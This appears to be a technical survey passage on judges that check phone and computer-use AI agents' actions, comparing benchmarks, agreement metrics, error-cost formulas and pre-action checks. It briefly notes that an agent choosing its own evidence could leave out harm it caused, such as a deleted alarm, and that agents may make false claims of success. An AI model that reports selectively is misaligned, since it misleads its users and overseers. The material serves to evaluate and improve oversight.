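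The trained agents completed more tasks. On AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 phone tasks, Qwen3-8B improved from 10.1% to 36.2% and Qwen3-32B from 18.1% to 34.8%. But some of this gain came from practising phone tasks. When Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on an existing dataset for the same practice tasks, without evidence gathering, it reached 19.6%. Training on examples with evidence raised this to 26.8%, and reinforcement learning brought it to 36.2%. The examples with evidence also came from different models, so they may have been better in other ways.

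The "snapshots" in these experiments were text descriptions of the screen, not images. A language model scored the final results by reading the whole run. Cai and colleagues don't report how often the agents made false claims. An agent that chooses its own evidence could leave out something important. For example, a screenshot of the new 8:25 alarm wouldn't show that the agent had deleted another alarm.

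*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge decide what to look for. After the agent has finished, the judge lists the conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second program then operates the phone to check the unresolved ones, for up to two rounds. The aim is to give agents more accurate rewards during training.

The table shows how often different judges agreed with MobileWorld's scoring code on 100 runs.

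| Judge | Can investigate the phone | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | Yes | 64.0% |
| Best judge using only recorded screenshots | No | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | Yes | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained to investigate | Yes | 77.5% |

Without training, access to the phone made little difference. The prompted Qwen model did about as well as the best judge that saw only screenshots, and GPT-5.4 did worse. Training added four points, even though it used only desktop tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to learning which checks are worth making and when to stop. Investigating also carries some risk. For example, opening a message could mark it as read.

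## How the reliability of a judge is measured

VeriCUA's agreement rates measure how often its judges matched MobileWorld's scoring code. The rates don't separate accepted failures from rejected successes, and they don't cover judgements of single taps. Researchers have several other tests for measuring these, and a judge can do well on one test and badly on another.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
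|---|---|---|
| Label real steps | How often the judge makes each error on mistakes that agents actually make | Whether better verdicts would help an agent |
| Manufacture failures | The same error rates on far more examples, with little labelling by hand | How the judge does on real failures, which may look different |
| Compare with human annotators | How closely the judge matches people | Who is right when they disagree |
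| Judge whole runs | Whether the judge recognises a finished task | Whether it can judge a single step |
| Run an agent with the judge on and off | Whether the judge is useful to that agent | How often its verdicts are right |

The methods overlap, because people usually supply or check the labels on real steps.

### Manufactured failures in GUI-Reflection

Guo and colleagues had to check all 1,082 of their test actions by hand. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of this work by building examples from recordings of successful phone tasks. Its action-verification task gives a model two consecutive screenshots and a purpose, and asks whether the action between the screenshots achieved that purpose. The model must answer with only "Yes" or "No".

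For a positive example, the purpose comes from the description of the recorded action. For a negative example, the screenshots stay the same, but Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a purpose that the action did not achieve. This false purpose must confuse someone who doesn't know the app, and it must be achievable by a different single action on the first screen. Suppose the recording shows a tap on the plus button in a clock app, which opens a time picker. The true purpose is to add an alarm. A false one might be to change the time of an existing alarm, which could open a similar picker.

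The test has 603 positive and 603 negative examples, which human annotators screened for mistakes. It covers only clicks, long presses and scrolls. Because the two groups are the same size, plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

| Model | True purposes accepted | False purposes rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.4% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 93.1% | 86.7% |
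| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4% | 69.3% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.6% | 57.5% | 71.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 74.5% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B after ordinary training on screens | 94.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| The same training plus verification examples | 81.6% | 93.5% | 87.6% |

The last three rows show the main result. Ordinary training, which teaches a model to find and describe things on a screen, made this model answer "Yes" to almost everything. Adding about 32,000 pairs of verification examples made it a better judge than it was before the ordinary training.

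A judge can't do well on this test by only checking whether the screen changed, because it would give the same answer to both versions of an example and score 50%. But the recorded actions nearly always worked, so the test contains few or no taps that did nothing. In VeriGUI's artificial failures, the screen never changes, so they don't include failed actions that changed the screen.

Guo and colleagues later took a GUI-Reflection model trained on this task and tested it on their real phone actions. It accepted 84.8% of the valid actions, much as before, but rejected only 29.2% of the invalid ones. Manufactured training examples may not be the only cause, because the two tests differ in several ways. Guo and colleagues also required a valid action to make progress on the phone task, and the model may have kept accepting any action that achieved that action's own purpose. Their prompt also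 asked for conditions and reasons, which the model had not practised giving in its training task.

General models changed in the other direction. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 83% of the true purposes in Wu and colleagues' test but only 16% of the valid steps in Guo and colleagues' test. This also suggests that strictness depends on more than the model.

In a later training stage, Wu and colleagues manufactured failures in two more ways. They rewrote the task so that a recorded action became a plausible mistake, leaving the agent on a wrong page that it had to exit. They also inserted actions that have no effect, such as scrolling at the bottom of a list. With these examples, success on a set of harder phone tasks rose from 14.6% to 23.6%, and then to 34.7% when the agent also learned from its own mistakes in live apps. These figures measure task success, so they don't show how much of the gain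 came from better judgement.

### Agreement on 200 steps

Bu and colleagues used three model-based judges to select training data for desktop agents, and compared all three with human annotators. The action critic uses the screens before and after an action to judge whether it worked, which is close to E (execution success). The progress critic judges whether a proposed action is sensible and likely to help. This is closer to V (task progress), but the critic isn't given the screen after the action, so its verdict is a prediction. The third judge, based on an earlier system called WebJudge, assesses whole runs.

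| Judge | Sample | Agreement with people | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action critic | 200 steps | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| Progress critic | 200 steps | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Judge of whole runs | 500 tasks | 90.0% | about 77% |

The second figure in each row is F1, which leaves out correct rejections:

F1 = 2CA / (2CA + FA + FR)

Here CA, FA and FR are the numbers of correct acceptances, false acceptances and false rejections. If Bu and colleagues calculated F1 in this usual way, we can combine it with the agreement rate to work out roughly what each sample contained:

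share of correct acceptances = F1 × (1 − agreement) / (2 × (1 − F1))

For the action critic, this gives 0.904 × 0.094 / (2 × 0.096), or about 44%. Correct rejections make up 46%, and errors the remaining 9%. The sample was therefore split fairly evenly between valid and invalid steps, so a critic that approved every step would have agreed with people on little more than half.

The judge of whole runs agreed with people on 90% of runs, correctly accepting 17% and correctly rejecting 73%. A judge that rejected every run would have agreed with people at least 73% of the time, so 90% agreement is much less impressive here than it is for the action critic.

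F1 still doesn't show which error a judge tends to make. If the action critic made only one kind of error, it either approved about one in six invalid steps or rejected about one in six valid ones. With a sample this small, chance alone could also move the agreement rates by about four percentage points either way. A share of exactly 200 verdicts would be a multiple of 0.5%, and neither rate is, so Bu and colleagues may have averaged over several annotators or dropped some steps.

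### Process, outcome and Cohen's kappa

Whole runs raise another problem, because an agent can do everything right and still fail. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes a judge of web runs, the Universal Verifier, that gives two separate scores. Before it sees the run, a model writes a list of criteria for the task and assigns points to each. The process score is the share of points the agent earns:

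process score = points earned / points available

The calculation leaves out criteria that turn out not to apply, such as reporting the price of a window seat when there are no flights. The outcome is a single yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Suppose an agent finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall. It can receive full marks for process, but the outcome is a failure because the user doesn't have the product. With a single score, the judge would have to either excuse the failure or blame the agent for it. The same problem arises with phone agents when a sensible tap fails because the network is slow.

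The paper reports a false-positive rate (the share of failures that the judge accepts) and a false-negative rate (the share of successes that it rejects). The table gives both rates for outcome verdicts by the Universal Verifier and two earlier judges. The researchers' own annotators labelled 140 of the runs, and an outside company's annotators labelled another 106.

| Judge | False positives, 140 runs | False negatives, 140 runs | Kappa, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | False negatives, 106 runs | Kappa, 106 runs |
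|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier almost never accepts a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of the successful ones. Part of this strictness comes from its model, GPT-5.2. Switching WebVoyager's judge to the same model lowered its false-positive rate on the 140 runs from 45% to 10% and raised its false-negative rate from 24% to 44%.

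Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Take the earlier example of a judge that accepts 60 of 80 valid steps and rejects 18 of 20 invalid ones. Its observed agreement with the labels is the same as its plain accuracy, 78%. In total, it accepts 62 steps and rejects 38. If its verdicts had nothing to do with the labels, both would say "valid" in 0.62 × 0.80 = 49.6% of cases and "invalid" in 0.38 × 0.20 = 7.6%. Chance agreement is therefore 57.2%, and:

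kappa = (0.78 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.49

A judge that accepts all 100 steps has an observed agreement of 80%, but its chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is 0.

Kappa depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the judge, so kappas from different sets of runs are hard to compare. If the same judge checks an agent with only 40 valid steps in 100, and the judge's two error rates stay the same, its kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.66. The Universal Verifier agreed with people on 81% of the first set of runs and 88% of the second, yet its kappa was lower on the second. Its error rates imply that more than half the runs in the first set succeeded, and about a sixth in the second.

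Even with identical prompts on the same 140 runs, the Universal Verifier's kappa for outcomes ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across repeats, because the model wrote somewhat different criteria each time. An AI agent that was trying to improve the prompts had kept one change partly because of a lucky score, and kappa fell back to 0.64 when the test was repeated without further changes. A different sample of 140 runs could easily shift kappa by another 0.1. The researchers also developed the Universal Verifier on these runs over 32 rounds of changes, so the outside company's 106 runs are a fairer test.

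### Does a more accurate judge make a better agent?

In *MobileForge*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of judges on phone runs and used the judges' verdicts to train agents. Their critic reads a finished run, decides whether the task succeeded, and labels each step as reasonable or not. They compared two versions of the critic, each with a different model making the final decisions, against reference labels on 400 runs.

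The paper reports precision (the share of approvals that are correct) and recall (the share of successes or valid steps that the critic accepts). The next table shows the share of failures that the critic accepts, calculated from precision, recall and the agreement rates.

| Final decisions by | Agreement on runs | Failed runs accepted | Agreement on steps | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps accepted |
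|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.8% | 14.5% | 86.5% | 94.4% | about 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.0% | 30.4% | 71.4% | 91.9% | about 49% |

The Qwen critic accepted about half of the invalid steps, but the agent trained with it did about as well as the one trained with the Gemini critic. After training with either critic, the agent completed 52 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks on the first attempt, up from 47 before training. On MobileWorld, it completed 13 of 117 tasks after training with the Gemini critic and 11 with the Qwen critic, up from nine. With gains this small, the test could hardly have distinguished a good critic from a poor one. Liu and colleagues also trained only on steps that the critic had approved, so its false rejections removed some useful examples but didn't teach the agent anything wrong.

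Comparing live task results with and without a judge can be just as uninformative about the judge's accuracy. Guo and colleagues tested several judges on their 1,082 labelled actions and with two live agents on MobileWorld. All the judges in the table wrote down conditions before giving a verdict.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on labelled actions | Tasks completed by MAI-UI-8B | Tasks completed by GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
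|---|---|---|---|
| No separate check | – | 25 | 34 |
| GUI-Reflection-8B | 57.0% | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.2% | 34 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 35 | 46 |
| Q-Reflector | 81.5% | 42 | 54 |

GUI-Reflection was barely better than chance on the labelled actions, yet it helped the live agents about as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Differences of a few tasks could easily be due to chance. It is also possible that much of the benefit doesn't depend on accurate verdicts. After every rejection, the agent is told not to repeat the same coordinates or text, which might break a loop even if the judge rejected the step for a bad reason.

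A useful control would be a judge that rejects steps at random, as often as the real judge does, and sends the same instruction. If the agent improved almost as much with random rejections, little of the improvement would be due to the real judge's verdicts. The researchers could also repeat each run, as Ma and colleagues did when they averaged three runs for each desktop judge.

### Why a good score can mislead

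Failures that are easy to spot make a judge look more reliable than it is. If the screen after an action comes from an unrelated task, a model can reject the step without understanding the action. In EvoGUI, the best model almost always spotted a wrong screen from another session, but did much worse when the wrong screen came from the same session. Wu and colleagues' confusing purposes avoid this weakness, but Gemini wrote them, while the true purposes came from descriptions of the recorded actions. A model trained on thousands of these examples could learn to tell the two apart by style. Repeating the test with blank screenshots would reveal this, because a model that relies on the screens should then score about 50%.

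People may also disagree about whether a preparatory step counts as progress. When two annotators judged the same web runs in the Universal Verifier study, their kappa was 0.57 for the outcome but only 0.45 for the process. An expert in the same study reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful and considered eight of them failures. So when a judge disagrees with a label, the judge is not always wrong.

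Some judges have verdicts for unclear cases. The desktop judge in *EchoPath* (2026) can answer "progressed" when the expected result isn't fully visible but the screen has clearly moved toward it, for example because a save dialog has opened. The judge in *OS-Themis* (2026) can answer "uncertain" when the screenshots don't show whether the step worked. Like Coati's UNKNOWN, these answers mean the judge doesn't have to guess, but they complicate scoring. Counting "progressed" as a rejection would make the judge look strict, and leaving out every "uncertain" case would remove the hardest steps from the test.

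Human labels can also shift toward a model's verdicts when annotators see those verdicts. The Universal Verifier study had the outside annotators judge each run before and after they saw the verifier's answer. Kappa between the verifier and the annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure.

Some of these changes were real corrections. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters but missed a cheaper car in the results, and the annotator noticed the mistake only after seeing the verifier's output. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. A new group of annotators who saw the evidence but not the verdict could help distinguish corrections from deference.

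This affects one of the paper's main claims, that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. The claim is based on a kappa of 0.58 for the verifier and 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators, but the 0.58 was measured against labels people gave after seeing the verifier's answer. On labels people gave unaided, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators.

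Other studies carry a similar risk. Bu and colleagues asked annotators to double-check the verdicts of their whole-run judges, so those verdicts may have influenced the labels. GPT-5.2 drafted the labels for the 1,082 phone actions and was then tested on the same actions, although Guo and colleagues' reviewers identified the visible changes independently of its drafts. In GUI-Reflection, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the false purposes and was then tested on whether it rejected them. This gave it no obvious advantage, since GPT-4o rejected more of them.

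Finally, a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. Suppose an agent tries to tap the clock icon but opens the calendar, and the judge rejects the step because "the clock app is still loading". The verdict is right, but the explanation will make the agent wait on the wrong page. Wu and colleagues' test can't detect this because the model answers only "Yes" or "No". Guo and colleagues' judges write explanations, and the agent receives parts of them, but the accuracy figures cover only the verdicts.

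A judge's explanations can greatly affect how often an agent succeeds. In MobileForge, the critic wrote advice after each attempt at a task. Given repeated attempts at each of 200 generated tasks, the agent succeeded at least once on 77% of them with this advice and 52% without it. The critic presumably decided which attempts had succeeded, so the exact gain is uncertain.

### What a report on a judge should contain

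A developer choosing a judge for a phone agent would need a report with:

- The numbers of correct and false acceptances and rejections. Readers can calculate accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and kappa from these four counts, but can't always recover the counts from a single score.
- Separate results for E and V, and for steps that changed nothing and steps that led to a wrong page.
- The source of the failures, including which agent made them or how the researchers manufactured them.
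- Labels from at least two people who haven't seen any model's verdict, with the agreement between them.
- The number of "uncertain" or unusable answers, and how the researchers scored them.
- The exact model and prompt, with the spread over repeated runs on steps that played no part in choosing either.
- A check by people of whether the explanations describe what actually happened on the screen.
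- Task success without the judge, with the judge, and with random rejections at the same rate, over several runs.

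## Which error costs more

Designers of judges disagree about which error is worse. In their training rewards, Zhang and colleagues treated false acceptance as worse, because later steps build on the mistake, while Guo and colleagues treated false rejection as slightly worse, because the agent may redo good work or give up. Neither team measured how much harm the errors did. Each could be right about its own agent, because the harm depends on how often the agent's steps fail and what the software does after a rejection.

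### The expected cost of a step

Suppose a false rejection does harm R and a false acceptance does harm A, measured in wasted steps or any other unit, and correct verdicts do no harm. Let p be the share of the agent's steps that are valid, a the share of valid steps that the judge accepts, and r the share of invalid steps that it rejects.

A false rejection happens when a step is valid (p) and the judge rejects it (1 − a). A false acceptance happens when a step is invalid (1 − p) and the judge accepts it (1 − r). The average cost per step is therefore:

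cost = p(1 − a)R + (1 − p)(1 − r)A

In Guo and colleagues' test on 1,082 phone actions, GPT-5.2 was a strict judge (a = 51.4%, r = 95.1%) and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B a lenient one (a = 92.3%, r = 57.8%). With 56.7% of the steps valid, their costs are:

GPT-5.2: 0.275R + 0.021A

GUI-Owl: 0.043R + 0.183A

GPT-5.2 is the better judge only if the penalty for a false acceptance (A) is more than about 1.4 times the penalty for a false rejection (R). In VeriGUI's training rewards, relative to a correct verdict, a false acceptance loses twice as many points as a false rejection, so A = 2R and GPT-5.2 would be the better judge. In Q-Reflector's training rewards, A = 0.8R, which favours GUI-Owl.

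### When most steps are valid

GPT-5.2 is harder to justify as the judge when the agent makes fewer mistakes. If 90 of an agent's 100 steps are valid, GPT-5.2 would wrongly reject about 44 of them and accept 0.5 of the ten invalid steps. GUI-Owl would wrongly reject about seven and accept about four. Using GPT-5.2 would therefore prevent fewer than four false acceptances but add about 37 false rejections. That is worthwhile only if a false acceptance (A) is more than about 9.9 times as harmful as a false rejection (R).

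For these two judges, the break-even point is about 1.1 × p / (1 − p), so it rises quickly as p approaches 1.

| Valid steps | GPT-5.2 is cheaper if A exceeds | GPT-5.2's rejections that are wrong | GUI-Owl's approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.7R | 25% | 41% |
| 56.7% | 1.4R | 40% | 26% |
| 80% | 4.4R | 67% | 10% |
| 90% | 9.9R | 82% | 5% |
| 95% | 20.8R | 91% | 2% |

A developer can also use no judge and accept every step, which gives an expected loss of (1 − p)A. When 90% of steps are valid, GUI-Owl is better than no judge only if A exceeds 1.2R, and GPT-5.2 only if A exceeds 4.6R. This is one reason MobileUse gained from skipping checks when its agent was confident.

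A judge can be strict without rejecting as many valid steps as GPT-5.2 did. In the same test, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 74 more of the 613 valid steps than GPT-5.2, and only three more of the 469 invalid ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the better choice unless a false acceptance does far more harm than a false rejection.

The table assumes that a and r stay the same as p changes, which is unlikely. A stronger agent makes different mistakes, which may be harder to spot, and the judge's strictness can change too. In the test, GPT-5.2 rejected 49% of valid steps and a larger share of invalid ones, so at those rates it would reject at least 49% of any agent's steps. In the earlier MobileWorld runs with Seed-2.0-Pro, it rejected only 19.3%. The set-up also differed, so we can't say how much of the gap came from the stronger agent. The formula is still useful for seeing which way the balance shifts,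 but a developer would need to measure a and r again for each agent.

### What a rejection triggers

R depends heavily on what the software does with the verdict.

| Response to a rejection | Example | Cost if the step was valid |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a hint | Q-Reflector | Some extra text, and perhaps a needless change of approach |
| Go back a page | Mobile-Agent-v2, after an "erroneous" verdict | The lost step and the work of repeating it |
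| End the run | Mobile-Agent-E, after three failures in a row | The rest of the task |

In Guo and colleagues' latest MobileWorld runs, a "No" from the judge only adds a hint to the agent's next input. It doesn't undo the action, and rejections never end the run. If the judge wrongly rejects the tap that opened the time picker, the picker stays open and the agent can ignore the hint.

A strict judge makes many mistakes but can still raise task success, perhaps because a false rejection does little harm. With GPT-5.2's checks, GUI-Owl completed 50 tasks and MAI-UI-8B completed 34, more than each did without a separate check. Both models are more lenient judges than GPT-5.2, and when they judged themselves, also writing conditions first, they completed 49 and 32.

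Wrong rejections do far more harm when they can end the run. Suppose an agent takes 14 valid steps, about the average for an AndroidWorld task, and the software stops it after three rejections in a row. If each verdict is independent, a judge that rejects valid steps as often as GPT-5.2 did in testing would stop about 62% of these runs, compared with about 0.5% for a judge with GUI-Owl's rate. Real errors tend to cluster on confusing pages, so these figures are only illustrative. But early stopping did cause many of the failures in an earlier version of Coati.

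A also varies. The agent sees the next screen whatever the judge decides, so it may notice an obvious failure that the judge approved. It is less likely to notice a wrong value in a saved form.

Researchers could measure how much harm each error does by changing one verdict in an otherwise identical run, then comparing task success and the number of steps. They would need separate measurements for each kind of response, since an R measured with hints is weak evidence about an agent that goes back or stops.

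The formula also leaves out the tokens that the check itself uses. With GUI-Owl as the agent, GPT-5.2's checks raised the average input from about 144,000 to 234,000 tokens per task. A judge can sometimes shorten runs enough to save more tokens than it uses. With MAI-UI as the agent, a version of Q-Reflector that wrote no conditions lowered the average from about 335,000 to 262,000.

### Actions that cannot be undone

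Some false acceptances are so harmful that a strict judge is worth using despite its mistakes. Suppose an agent is about to submit an order, and 90% of such orders are correct. Suppose also that an unnecessary second look does harm R, and submitting a wrong order does harm 100R. At the test error rates, the average harm per order would be 10R without a check, 4.3R with GUI-Owl and 0.9R with GPT-5.2.

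This calculation only applies if the check comes before the tap. A judge that compares the screens before and after a payment can report a mistake only once the money has gone. Guo and colleagues recommend that agents get the user's explicit confirmation before payments and deletions. Other researchers have built automatic checks that run before an action.

These checks have to predict an action's effect. They can catch a bad plan or a tap aimed at the wrong button, but they can't detect that the phone failed to register a tap or that a page didn't load.

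### V-Droid scores every possible action

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *V-Droid*, built an agent around a judge that runs before the action. Most agents have a model write the next action. V-Droid has software list the possible actions, and a model judges each one:

1. The software reads the accessibility tree and lists the possible taps, long presses, scrolls and text entries. It adds general actions such as opening an app, going back and declaring the task complete.
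2. For each candidate, a model receives the task, the screen, a summary of earlier steps and a question about whether the action would help. It may answer only "Yes" or "No".
3. A small added layer turns the probabilities of the model's first token into a score.
4. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest score. If the action needs text or the name of an app, a language model supplies it first.

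On the alarm list, for example, the candidates include each existing alarm, the plus button and "back". A good judge gives the plus button the highest score.

V-Droid scores about 50 candidates per step, yet a decision takes 0.7 seconds because the model produces one token per candidate and can judge many candidates at once. The prompts also share most of their text, which the software processes only once. On a single graphics card, this reuse cut the time per decision from 7.8 seconds to 1.0.

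Dai and colleagues trained the judge, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, on pairs of actions from the same screen. One action in each pair was right and the other wrong. If their scores are s₁ and s₂, the training loss is:

loss = −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the right action scores 2 and the wrong one 0, the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, it is about 2.13. Training lowers the loss by scoring right actions higher than wrong ones. A step with 50 candidates and one right action gives 49 pairs of a right and a wrong action, so a modest number of recorded tasks yields a lot of training data.

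About 2.5% of the pairs started from a wrong page or a wrong entry, where the right action was to undo the mistake, for example by going back or clearing the text. When there were too many of these pairs, the agent learned to go back continually.

V-Droid completed 59.5% of AndroidWorld's tasks, a record when the work first appeared in 2025. It completed 38.3% of the tasks on AndroidLab and 49% on MobileAgentBench, whose apps Dai and colleagues had kept out of the training data. They also compared ways of using the models on AndroidWorld. The trained versions in this table learned from the same recorded tasks, which made up about half of the final training data.

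| Model | How it chooses an action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Writes the action | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 | Scores each candidate | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | Scores each candidate | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Writes its reasoning and the action | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Picks a number from the list | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on pairs | Scores each candidate | 47.4% |

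GPT-4 completed about six more tasks with scoring, which could be chance. The trained model's lead is larger, but the last version differs from the others in its training method as well as in how it chooses. The untrained Llama model failed completely, which shows that judging candidates isn't always easy.

V-Droid avoids part of the trade-off between strict and lenient judges because its choice depends only on how the candidate actions rank. If a judge scores every candidate too low by the same amount, the agent still makes the same choice. But this also means that the agent always does something, even when every candidate is bad. To stop a wrong payment, it would need a minimum score or another reason to pause.

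V-Droid's choice was more likely to be wrong when several candidate actions had similar scores. In the last two rounds of data collection, a simple cutoff based on the spread of the scores correctly predicted whether a step was right 71% to 76% of the time. Dai and colleagues used this cutoff to decide which steps people should review, and suggest that the agent could think for longer at uncertain steps.

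V-Droid scored actions in advance, but it still relied on information about what earlier actions had done. Its 59.5% success rate depended on GPT-4 writing a summary after each step. Success fell to 46.1% when simple rules wrote the summaries by comparing the screen's contents before and after each step, and to 40.0% with only a list of past actions.

### A judge with a record of past steps

*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge, HiViG, that combines a check before each action with a record of earlier results. HiViG is an 8-billion-parameter model that works with phone, web and desktop agents, and it runs twice per step.

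HiViG first compares the screens before and after the previous action and updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved. The agent then proposes an action. If the action involves a position on the screen, the software draws a red X there. HiViG identifies what lies under the X, predicts what will happen and decides whether that would help. If it answers "Good", the action goes ahead. If it answers "Bad", it names the type of error and explains it, and the agent gets one chance to revise the action.

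The X matters because an agent's description of its action may not match the coordinates it gives. In a web example, the agent wrote that it would click the "Sales" menu, but its coordinates were on the "Catalog" icon. GUI-Critic-R1, an earlier judge trained for phones, relied on the description and approved the click, while HiViG detected the mismatch. Lee and colleagues had hidden the agent's description in 30% of HiViG's training examples to encourage it to detect such mismatches.

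The next table shows the results on AndroidLab's 138 phone tasks.

| Judge | Qwen3-VL-32B as the agent | Gemini 3 Flash as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, prompted | 46.9% | 55.8% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 49.3% | 53.6% |
| HiViG | 51.5% | 61.6% |

GUI-Critic-R1 helped the weaker agent complete seven more tasks, but the stronger agent completed six fewer with it. This fits the cost formula if the stronger agent takes more valid steps and the judge keeps rejecting some of them. The weaker agent's gains persisted over three runs, in which it averaged 44.4% without a judge, 49.0% with GUI-Critic-R1 and 51.9% with HiViG. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the Gemini runs, so the stronger agent's loss could be due to chance.

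Much of HiViG's benefit may come from its summaries. On 154 web tasks, Gemini 3 Flash completed 30.0% with neither the summaries nor the check before each action, 35.1% with only the check, 42.9% with only the summaries and 45.5% with both. Once the agent had the summaries, adding the check helped it complete about four more tasks.

The summaries can also contain false acceptances. In one phone task, the agent tried to delete an alarm but only closed its detailed settings, and HiViG recorded the alarm as deleted.

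Lee and colleagues give the danger of irreversible actions as one reason for the early check, but HiViG rarely intervenes. On a separate test of proposed actions, it wrongly rejected only 1.9% of the valid ones, 89.7% of its rejections were correct, and its overall accuracy was 59.3%. These figures imply that about 52% of the actions were valid and that HiViG caught only about 18% of the invalid ones.

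In the order example above, a judge with these rates would lower the cost only from 10R to about 8.2R. With 90% of actions valid, only about half of its rejections would be correct, fewer than the 89.7% suggests. Such a judge is well suited to giving occasional advice without disturbing a good agent, but it would let most wrong payments through.

### Coati's check before a commit

An agent can use different judges for different actions. In *Coati*, Ying and colleagues describe an extra check for taps that commit the agent to something. It applies when Coati's fast route chooses a control with a label such as "Submit", "Save", "Send", "Confirm" or "Pay". Before the tap, a model checks whether the screenshot shows every value the task requires. If a value is missing or wrong, the larger model takes over and receives a note about the problem.

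In one run on a physical phone, the task was to order three copies of an item. The agent filled in the form but left the quantity at two, then chose "Submit order". The check caught the wrong quantity before the order went through. The larger model tapped the plus button once more, another check confirmed the change, and the agent submitted the correct order. Without the early check, only Coati's check of the finished task could have caught the mistake, after the order had been placed.

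Commits are rare, so checking them adds only about one model call per task. A false rejection usually just makes the agent recheck the form, so a strict judge is practical here even if nearly all of the agent's steps are valid.

Ying and colleagues report this one success but no error rates for the check. The check also runs only if the label is recognised. "Delete" isn't among the examples they list, and an app might show only an icon for "send". Submitting a correctly filled form can still be a mistake, for instance if the agent has already placed the order. If the check itself fails, the tap goes ahead, which is sensible for saving a note, but for a payment it would be safer to ask the user.

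The agent also needs to know what happened after the tap. If a payment page freezes and the judge wrongly reports a failure, the agent could pay twice. In that case, a false rejection is as serious as a false acceptance, and neither a strict nor a lenient judge is safe. It would be better for the judge to return "unknown" and for the agent to check the order history for the payment before trying again.
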